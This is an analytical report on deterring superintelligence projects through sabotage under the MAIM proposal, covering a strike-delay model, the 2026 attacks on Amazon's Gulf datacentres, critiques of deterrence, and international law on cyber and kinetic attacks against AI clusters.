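One researcher has built a quantitative model of how much physically destroying AI chips would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The model covers strikes on datacentres and chip factories but not malware, so its results don't directly apply to an attack like Stuxnet.

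The model starts from the amount of computation needed to train such a system. It uses a published forecast for the growth in the world's AI chips, and data from the research group Epoch AI for each country's share and how that share is spread among sites. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The modeller cuts this to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, assuming that smuggling, legal imports and remote rental will have become harder. Another model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how quickly software improves as computing power grows. The modeller then removes some of the chips, recalculates when the country reaches its goal, and compares that date with the one for an undisturbed project.

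| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, datacentres only | 50 to 90 per cent of existing computing power, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply only | The few factories that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much shorter if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Both | Peak delay not much longer, but late attacks still work |
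| Maximal | Both, then 90 per cent of new computing power every month | Much longer delay |

The modeller sums up the results as a delay of roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

An early attack does more damage because the defender still needs chips that the factories have yet to make. But early on, governments have the least evidence that a rival's AI is dangerous enough to justify bombing its territory. By the time they have that evidence, the defender has installed most of the chips it needs. The modeller also expects that an attack would have to hit several dozen targets on the soil of a nuclear power, some with more than one building to destroy.

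These figures depend on forecasts of chip production and software progress, which nobody can check against experience yet. The three-year limit is particularly sensitive to the software forecast. It assumes that AI systems will by then be speeding up AI research, so that better software soon makes up for missing hardware. If they speed it up less than assumed, the same strikes would cause a longer delay.

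### How quickly new chips replace lost ones

Simple arithmetic explains most of this pattern. Suppose a country's installed computing power is C and doubles every D months, because new chips arrive on a schedule that the attack does not interrupt. After t months, the deliveries since the attack amount to C × (2^(t/D) − 1). If the attack destroyed a fraction f of the original stock, the country now has

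(1 − f) × C + C × (2^(t/D) − 1) = C × (2^(t/D) − f).

This equals C again when 2^(t/D) = 1 + f, so the stock recovers after D × log₂(1 + f) months. Losing half the stock takes 0.58 D to recover from, and losing 90 per cent takes 0.93 D. Losing everything takes exactly D, because over the next doubling time the country would receive as many chips as it had to begin with.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If computing power also doubled every year, it would return to its old level after about 7 months in the first case and 11 in the second. Because chips are also improving, computing power may double faster than that, which would shorten the recovery.

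The time needed to return to the old level of computing power measures the delay only if that level was enough for the project. A project that needs K times as much computing power as it had before the attack would have reached its goal after D × log₂(K) months without the attack. If the attack also cuts later deliveries to a fraction s of the schedule, the project reaches its goal after D × log₂(1 + (K − 1 + f)/s) months. The delay is the difference between these two times. The next table shows it in months for a doubling time of 12 months.

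| Attack | Goal needs the existing computing power | Goal needs twice as much | Goal needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy half the stock | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Destroy 90 per cent of the stock | 11 | 6 | 1½ |
| Cut deliveries by 90 per cent, destroy nothing | 0 | 30 | 38 |
| Destroy 90 per cent and cut deliveries by 90 per cent | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The same pattern appears in the strike model. Bombing datacentres delays a distant goal only slightly, because later chip deliveries far exceed what the attacker destroyed. Cutting off the chip supply delays a distant goal a great deal but has no effect once the defender has the chips it needs. Doing both keeps the delay steady however near the goal is.

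The formula applies to a single attack, with replacement chips that do the same work, buildings and power ready for them, and an owner still willing to pay. It also leaves out software progress, which shortens the delay. Epoch AI estimates that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued after an attack, the 40 months in the last row would shrink to 16, and the 11 months for destroying 90 per cent of the stock to under 7. But researchers need chips to test new techniques, so software would probably improve more slowly. The modeller's limit of three years for a late attack falls within the range of 16 to 40 months, although the doubling times used to calculate that range are only illustrative.

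### Pooling what survives

A government can also make up for lost chips by taking them from other users. In the strike model, the government gives 90% of the surviving chips, and of all later deliveries, to the leading company, which uses them only for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium strike. After an attack on chip supply alone, the leading company can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

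Suppose the leading company holds 25 per cent of its country's AI chips and an attack destroys 70 per cent of the country's total. The state then gives the company nine-tenths of the surviving chips, or 27 per cent of the original stock, slightly more than it had before. In the model, the company had been using 37 per cent of its chips to serve customers, so its research had about 16 per cent of the original stock before the attack and has all 27 per cent after it.

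In practice the transfer would be slower and less complete than in the model, where it happens in the same month as the strike. A government would need legal powers and would have to cut off businesses that depend on the chips. The surviving machines would also be in many places and might be of different makes, which would make it harder to train a single AI system on them.

How much pooling chips offsets the delay also depends on what the government would have done without the attack. The modeller expects that whatever fears lead one state to attack will also lead the other to take over its AI industry. If the government would have pooled its chips anyway, pooling does not count as recovery from the attack, and the true delay is closer to the estimate that leaves pooling out.

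### The strikes on Amazon's datacentres in the Gulf

A day after its war with the United States and Israel began, Iran hit Amazon's datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The strikes gave the first evidence of what happens to large commercial datacentres under attack. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes Amazon's account of structural damage, lost power and further damage from the water used on the fires. In April a second group of datacentres in Bahrain went down, taking Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline.

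Amazon divides each region into zones of one or more datacentres so that one zone can fail without stopping the others. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, the company said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what this arrangement was designed to withstand. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still repairing the other two UAE zones. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon gave no date for reopening either region. The company promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

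Most customers were disrupted for much less time than the buildings were out of service. After the March strike, Amazon began advising customers in Bahrain to move their work to other regions, and most had done so before the April disruption. Others restored backups elsewhere. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it in one place. An AI developer that stored every checkpoint at the site of its training run would face the same risk, but copying those files to a second region costs very little compared with the run.

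The strikes also removed only a small part of Amazon's capacity. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend 220 billion dollars on infrastructure this year. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* gives an estimate of at least 50 billion dollars per gigawatt for AI datacentres, including the chips. At that price, Amazon's whole budget would buy about 4.4 gigawatts, nearly six times the power that Project Rainier draws. Not all the money will go on AI, but a company spending this much could quickly replace a lost site if suppliers can deliver.

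The attacks on Amazon's datacentres in the Gulf are an imperfect guide to how long sabotage would stop an AI project. The damaged sites were ordinary cloud facilities, which tend to be far smaller than AI datacentres. Amazon also had little reason to rebuild quickly while customers could move elsewhere and the fighting continued. Tom's Hardware reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the first attack. A government that needed one particular cluster might rebuild faster, though it would have to wait for the newest chips.

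The strikes give better evidence on whether owners keep building, which both the strike model and the formula assume. According to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), work on large AI projects in the region worth more than 100 billion dollars has generally continued, though insurance costs have risen sharply and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed some deliveries. But Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI has not signed its lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in the UAE. The modeller expected attacks to frighten private investors, in which case the state would have to pay. The Emirati government is considering spreading the complex over several sites and building part of it underground, which would make it harder to hit but slower and more expensive to build.

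### Would the threat of delay deter anyone?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM may produce "a stalemate that postpones" superintelligence. They do not claim that sabotage would stop it for good, so a delay of a few years is compatible with their proposal. The proposal depends on governments giving up dangerous projects because they expect to lose them. Hendrycks and colleagues think a government should expect to lose even a buried datacentre, because rivals could sabotage it during its long construction.

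Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attacker could count on success. A cyberattack might not stop a project completely, and the owner could rebuild a bombed datacentre or move the training elsewhere. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because a retaliatory strike is almost certain to get through and do terrible damage. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage is believable, because the victim could retaliate. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk an American lead in AI than nuclear retaliation.

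Their article also says that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. They credit some of their points to *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, so the two critiques are not fully independent. The strike model is not fully independent either, because Delaney mentored the person who built it.

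In a reply under the article, a commenter writing as a co-author of the MAIM proposal draws the red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. The commenter argues that such an effort would probably take months, during which rivals could notice and disrupt it. This answers the objection in principle, but rivals would have to see inside a company's research to know when it had crossed the line. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish measures of how much of their research AI does, but the figures rise gradually, with no obvious point at which a rival would know to act.

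Another reply is that states should stay vulnerable to each other's sabotage, for example by agreeing to keep computing power concentrated in a few places. That would make the threat more reliable, but the Emirati plans suggest that owners who have been attacked want the opposite.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race to build AI that matches people at every mental task, and consider deterrence, such as MAIM, as one alternative. They argue that deterrence could slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently, because progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on any one cluster. Developers may eventually be able to surpass today's best systems without huge datacentres, and an attacker would then lose its main target.

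They also expect defences to improve. Leading projects may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own security flaws. Even in wars involving skilled cyber powers, few cyberattacks have had a large effect. If malware stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state might bomb a datacentre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a dangerous system there. Sabotage also becomes a weaker deterrent as it gets harder, whereas nuclear weapons have stayed reliable for decades.

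Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly reply that they want the stand-off to last only until governments have agreed on inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this, since they think deterrence might allow time to develop safety methods and negotiate. But they are undecided about pursuing it because it also raises the risk of war.

The strongest objection to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that its more believable threats would cause shorter delays. Malware could plausibly delay a project by months, and the attacker could repeat the attack only while its methods still worked. Delaying the project by years would require attacking factories and datacentres in several countries, and few leaders would believe a rival would do that over a training run. Threats of hidden sabotage are therefore more believable than threats of bombing, but they give a determined government less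 reason to stop.

### What a few months are worth

The value of a delay depends on how far ahead the project was. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI between 2022 and 2025. If the gap were still that size, a six-month delay to the American project would let China catch up, provided the sabotage didn't slow China too. An attack on chip factories in Taiwan would slow both countries, because China also depends on smuggled and imported chips. The modeller thinks a Chinese first strike would leave China further behind.

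A short delay could matter much more if AI systems begin to automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose this might speed up progress tenfold, compressing a decade into a year. At that rate, a leader stopped for three months would lose two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace, and a rival with the same ability could use the time to overtake it. But the leader would also recover more quickly, since its software would improve just as fast once work resumed. The attacker would have to strike early in the period of automated research and be ready to use the months it gained.

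A delay of a few months matters little when one state is years ahead. It also matters little when neither side is negotiating, because the victim spends the time rebuilding. Barnett and Scher suggest comparing the delay with the "breakout time", the time a state would need to develop a dangerous system in secret. Rivals must detect the effort and respond within that time. Sabotage lengthens the breakout time, and so does an agreement to dismantle some datacentres, but the agreement lasts longer and can include inspection.

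A delay is most useful while talks are under way, which is what the attackers at Natanz hoped for. If negotiators need six months to settle how inspections would work, sabotage could give them that time, provided the victim doesn't discover it and walk out. An open attack is more likely to wreck the talks. The modeller expects the victim to respond by moving its AI work into hardened, guarded sites under military control and speeding it up. That would leave less time for safety research and give rivals less chance to see what the victim was building.

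## Whether such sabotage is a use of force or an armed attack

A government that discovered sabotage in its AI project might also consider striking back. International law would allow an armed response only if the sabotage amounted to an "armed attack", the higher of two thresholds in the UN Charter. Lawyers still disagree about whether Stuxnet met that threshold, and no court has ruled on it.

### The two thresholds and the lesser wrongs

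Article 2(4) of the Charter requires states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled on a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States for backing rebels there. It held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that "scale and effects" distinguish them from the rest. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force without gaining the right to answer with force.

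Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found that every state that has addressed the question judges a cyber operation by its consequences, whatever the means. Most compare it with a conventional attack with the same results. The African Union's 55 members explain that an attack's scale covers factors such as its duration and targets, while its effects are the extent of the damage.

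Intervention and breaches of sovereignty are wrongs that fall short of a use of force. Intervention means using coercion to interfere in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections. A state breaches another's sovereignty when it causes harm on the other's territory without consent. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, most NATO members treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break, but Britain regards it only as a guiding principle. The victim of either wrong may not respond with force. It can take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, or adopt countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law permits to make a wrongdoer stop.

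The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify a necessary and proportionate forcible response, so it recognizes no gap between the thresholds for a use of force and an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that has publicly taken this position on cyber operations.

### Stuxnet and the Tallinn Manual

In 2009 NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, began a project to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Michael Schmitt, then of the US Naval War College, directed it. The experts he assembled published the first *Tallinn Manual* in 2013, and a second group published an expanded edition in 2017. The manual does not bind any government, but many have since adopted its tests.

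According to a passage quoted by SecurityWeek, the experts agreed that an operation that harms people or damages objects is at least a use of force. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that they unanimously considered Stuxnet a use of force. They disagreed about whether its effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack.

The argument that Stuxnet was an armed attack rests on a comparison with conventional weapons. If aircraft had broken several hundred centrifuges in a guarded state plant, most governments would probably have called it an armed attack, and the means are not supposed to matter. An opinion piece in The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, classes both Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid as armed attacks. It also says that a military response requires death, injury or substantial physical destruction comparable to a conventional attack. The Ukrainian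 blackout fits that standard poorly, and Stuxnet meets it only if breaking a few hundred replaceable machines counts as substantial destruction.

Stuxnet's repetition strengthens the argument somewhat. Its payload attacked about once a month, and the Tallinn experts thought a victim could add together related incidents by the same attacker, though no court has endorsed this.

On the other side, nobody reported any injuries at Natanz, Iran could replace the machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, concluded that Stuxnet was a use of force if it broke centrifuges, but arguably not an armed attack. His view fits the evidence better, because an air raid would also have endangered the people in the building. The court in the Nicaragua case also reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses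 of force.

Both views assume that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. In early 2011 Farwell and Rohozinski wrote that Iran's account of limited damage gave "only weak grounds" for calling Stuxnet a use of force. They added that states had not treated repairable damage without injuries as force, but their example was the constant probing of US Defense Department networks, which breaks nothing. Proof is a more serious problem, because inspectors recorded that centrifuges went out of use but not why. Iran would have needed evidence from inside the plant to prove that Stuxnet was the cause.

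Without that proof, Stuxnet would still have been a breach of sovereignty and, Roscini adds, an intervention if the attackers meant to coerce Iran. Coercion is hard to show when the attackers hid what they were doing, because a government cannot give in to pressure it does not know about. A lawyer could reply that the attackers coerced Iran by taking away control over its own nuclear policy.

### Could the attackers have justified it?

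Roscini concluded that Stuxnet could not have been a lawful countermeasure. A countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrongful act by the target state. Iran had defied Security Council resolutions ordering it to suspend enrichment, but Roscini saw no conclusive proof that it had broken its promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons. Only a state legally injured by the wrongful act could respond, and he thought neither the United States nor Israel, which has never joined the treaty, qualified.

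A secret operation also conflicts with the procedure for countermeasures because, except in urgent cases, a state must tell the wrongdoer that it has decided to take them and offer to negotiate. Stuxnet did better on proportionality, since it did little harm to computers outside its target. But a countermeasure may never involve force, so Stuxnet does not qualify if it physically damaged the centrifuges.

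The argument from self-defence fails because acquiring a nuclear weapon is not an armed attack. Under the traditional rule, which comes from an exchange between the United States and Britain in the 1840s, a state may act before an attack only if the need leaves "no moment for deliberation". Most of the Tallinn experts preferred a looser rule, under which a state may act once an attacker is clearly committed and the victim would lose its last chance to defend itself by waiting. Australia has adopted this looser rule, but the African Union's members lean against allowing any force before an attack occurs. On the public evidence, Stuxnet fails the looser rule too, because Iran had not openly chosen to build a bomb, let alone to use one.

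A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project would have a weaker legal case than Stuxnet's attackers. No treaty comparable to the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids building a powerful AI system, so the government could not justify the sabotage as a countermeasure, which must respond to an earlier unlawful act. Building such a system is not an armed attack either, so to claim self-defence the government would have to show that its rival was clearly committed to attacking it, perhaps with the finished system.

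### Silence and custom

International law comes partly from custom, which forms when states behave in a certain way because they believe the law allows or requires it. If states had openly accepted Stuxnet as lawful, they would have helped to raise the threshold at which a cyber operation counts as a use of force.

Iran's complaints were vague. At first its officials played down the damage. In September 2012 its foreign minister told the Security Council that the attack was "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the Charter's principles, and urged the Council to act against states that carried out such attacks. He did not call it a use of force or an armed attack. Members of Iran's UN mission did refer to Article 2(4) the following February, but in a newspaper article.

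The United States and Israel neither admitted to the operation nor defended it as lawful, and other governments said little. David Fidler, a legal scholar, argued in 2011 that this silence suggested states did not think the rules on force applied. He thought the big cyber powers wanted a high threshold so that they could keep using such tools. Roscini objected that silence cannot count as acceptance when nobody has claimed responsibility or offered a legal justification. He gave other explanations for the silence: Iran's neighbours were not unhappy about the delay to its nuclear programme, the facts were unclear, and some governments may have wanted to do the same.

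Roscini's legal argument is stronger, because states can only accept a legal claim that somebody has made. But if Fidler is right about motives, states that sabotage AI projects in secret can expect the same silence.

Published statements of position now provide better evidence of what states believe. The Council of Europe counts 35 states and two international organisations that have issued them, while The National gives more than 100 states. The larger number probably includes all 82 members of the African Union and the European Union. Collective statements tend to be less specific, and the EU's declaration of November 2024 leaves members free to take their own positions, as *A legal map of cyberspace* explains. A UN working group reported in July 2025 after five years of talks. According to The National, the group dropped a sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force because some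 participants objected.

### Ruined processors

Malware that physically destroyed a cluster's processors would be a use of force, for the same reason the Tallinn experts gave for Stuxnet. Whether it was also an armed attack would depend on how many processors it destroyed and whether people nearby were hurt. States have not set a threshold in money or machines. Replacing 100,000 processors would cost billions of dollars, which is more damage than many air raids cause, and the victim would have a strong case for calling it an armed attack even if nobody died.

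The American position would help the United States if it were the victim, because it could claim a right to respond with force without proving that the damage was especially grave. But if the United States destroyed Chinese processors, China would, under the same position, have the right to a necessary and proportionate armed response.

The processors' location may matter more than their owner's nationality. Article 2(4) protects a state's territory, so malware that ruined an American company's processors in the United Arab Emirates would be a use of force against the Emirates. If the damage amounted to an armed attack, the Emirati government could ask the United States for help. Private ownership would not necessarily weaken the claim. Iran's armed forces declared in 2020 that the ban on force covers vital infrastructure "whether owned by the public or private sector".

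### A facility out of use for weeks

An attack could leave the chips and the building intact but keep the cluster from running for three weeks. *Cyber operation against the power grid*, a scenario in the Cyber Law Toolkit's public database of legal scenarios, deals with a similar case. It concludes that the absence of destruction weighs strongly against calling the operation an armed attack, though some of the Tallinn experts would accept that severe harm to critical infrastructure can qualify without destruction.

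States differ more on this case than on physical damage. The table compares positions quoted in Schmitt's 2022 Lieber Institute post, *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, and by Schmitt and Pakkam. Where a state has addressed only armed attack, its view on the use of force follows, because every armed attack is also a use of force.

| State or group | Loss of function as a use of force | Loss of function as an armed attack |
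|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Possible, depending on the target, the attacker and the intended effects | Possible if critical infrastructure fails with serious consequences; limited or reversible effects may not be enough |
| Norway (2021) | Possible for severe disruption of power, telecommunications or banking | Possible if the attack disables critical infrastructure, depending on scale |
| Italy (2021) | Not ruled out when essential services stop | Possible if comparable to a conventional armed attack |
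| Singapore (2021) | Follows from its view of armed attack | Possible for a long outage of critical infrastructure |
| Ireland (2023) | Follows from its view of armed attack | Possible on a significant scale, with effects like those of a conventional assault |
| Netherlands (2019 and 2021) | Not ruled out for very serious economic harm | No international consensus |
| African Union (2024) | Only if comparable to conventional violence | Only the gravest uses of force |
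| United States (2021) | Likely for death, injury or significant destruction; otherwise depends on the case | Same threshold as for force |

More recent statements have changed the majority view only a little. ComplexDiscovery reports a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for the Tallinn centre, which found that 27 of NATO's 32 members had published a position by early 2026, ten of them only through the EU declaration. Many would consider severe non-physical harm, including economic harm, when deciding whether an operation was a use of force. Belgium published its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. China, one of the states most likely to be involved in a contest over AI, accepts "in theory" that the Charter's ban on force applies in cyberspace, according to EU Cyber Direct.

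UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, also found states divided over loss of function. But it examined what counts as an "attack" under the rules for conduct during war, which require armies to take precautions to protect civilians. A state that takes a broad view of "attack" under those rules has not necessarily agreed that loss of function is an armed attack in peacetime.

Much would depend on what the cluster was doing. States give the examples of power grids, banks and telecommunications, whose failure the public would feel at once. Sabotaging a cluster used only to train a model would mainly delay one company. A datacentre that also handled payments or hospital records would be much closer to Singapore's or Norway's examples. A three-week outage of a training cluster is therefore unlikely to be an armed attack under any position in the table, though a few governments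 might call it a use of force.

### A corrupted training run

Secretly corrupting a training run would be the hardest case to describe as force, because the cluster would suffer no damage and run normally but produce a worse model. The Tallinn experts suggested several factors for judging operations that cause no physical damage. Corrupting a run this way would score low on how immediate, direct and measurable its effects were, and high on how deeply the attacker had intruded.

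The loss could still be large. If the fault wasted 30 days on 100,000 rented processors, the computing time alone would be worth about 360 to 870 million dollars at the prices used earlier. But Norway has in mind widespread and destabilising economic harm, and one developer's wasted computing time is neither. The National article would exclude financial damage entirely, however large.

A victim could make two better arguments. Schmitt's test gives more weight to harm that touches critical national interests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace*, and a government might say that its leading AI project is such an interest. MAIM assumes that governments see it that way. The victim could also argue that the model was for military use, since France has said that penetrating its military systems to weaken its defences could be a use of force even without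 physical damage. Neither argument would persuade many governments at present. The answer would change if a developer unknowingly installed a corrupted model in something such as an aircraft and people died, because Australia counts indirect consequences that an attacker could reasonably expect.

The victim could probably complain only of a lesser wrong than a use of force. Intervention requires coercion, and Just Security gives the example of cyber operations so damaging to a small NATO member's economy that they force it to vote a certain way in the alliance. A state that secretly spoils a model is not demanding anything of the victim. A breach of sovereignty fits better, but British officials don't regard that as a separate legal wrong. In a 2016 speech cited in *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2024), a later adviser's account of the American position, the US State Department's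 legal adviser said that remote operations on another state's devices do not automatically break international law, especially if they have little or no effect.

Even less law covers the preparation. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether planting malware that does no physical damage breaches sovereignty, and international law does not prohibit spying as such. A state could therefore study a rival's cluster and leave code inside it without clearly breaking international law until it used the code.

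### Threatening sabotage without inviting an armed reply

Stuxnet's attackers never had to defend their operation in public, but a government that practised MAIM would have to announce its threat. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. A public threat to destroy a rival's processors would therefore break the UN Charter even if nobody carried it out, unless destroying them would be lawful. A threat to corrupt a training run would probably not break the Charter, because corrupting one is probably not a use of force.

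That gives a cautious government a reason to threaten only hidden or reversible sabotage. One such attack would usually delay the victim by only weeks or months, so the government would have to repeat its attacks, which would weaken its legal position. France, Singapore and NATO all say that a series of cyberattacks can add up to an armed attack even if none of them would qualify alone. The saboteur could not know in advance which attack would lead the victim to treat the series as an armed attack.

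The victim would also make the first judgement itself. NATO says it will decide case by case whether a cyberattack triggers its mutual defence clause, and this vagueness helps the defender by making it harder for an attacker to stay safely below the threshold. There is no agreed legal line for loss of function, so a government that wants its threat to seem limited cannot point to one to reassure its rival. States widely agree that the victim of an armed attack by computer may respond with missiles if that is necessary and proportionate.

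Making the threat more believable could also give the rival a legal argument for striking first. A government might publish a red line, show that it can destroy a rival's datacentres, and plant the code to do it in advance. Under Australia's rule, the rival might then argue that the government was clearly committed to attacking and that the rival would soon lose its last chance to defend itself. France accepts self-defence only against an attack that is imminent and certain, so a conditional threat would probably not be enough. The rival could not argue this if the threatened sabotage was too mild to be an armed attack.

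A government that announced the threat would also lose the legal protection that secrecy gave Stuxnet's attackers. According to an article in The National, courts want clear evidence linking an attack to a state, which is hard to produce quickly. But a government that had promised to sabotage a project would be the obvious suspect if the project failed, whether or not it was responsible, and a third country could exploit that.

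Governments might not follow the law closely. Farwell and Rohozinski expected politics and strategy to decide how states respond to cyberattacks, and Iran did not answer Stuxnet with open force even though the American reading of the law might have allowed it to. Legal arguments would matter more to allies and neutral governments deciding whom to support.

A treaty that banned certain AI projects could make some sabotage lawful, because a countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong and breaking the treaty would be one. Roscini doubted that every party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is injured when one breaks it, because the treaty binds nuclear and non-nuclear states differently. An AI treaty with the same limits for everyone could avoid that problem. The rules on countermeasures require a government to announce that it will act, but not how or when, which would suit a public threat.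 The government could then lawfully interrupt a forbidden project for as long as the violation continued, provided that it did not damage the machines.
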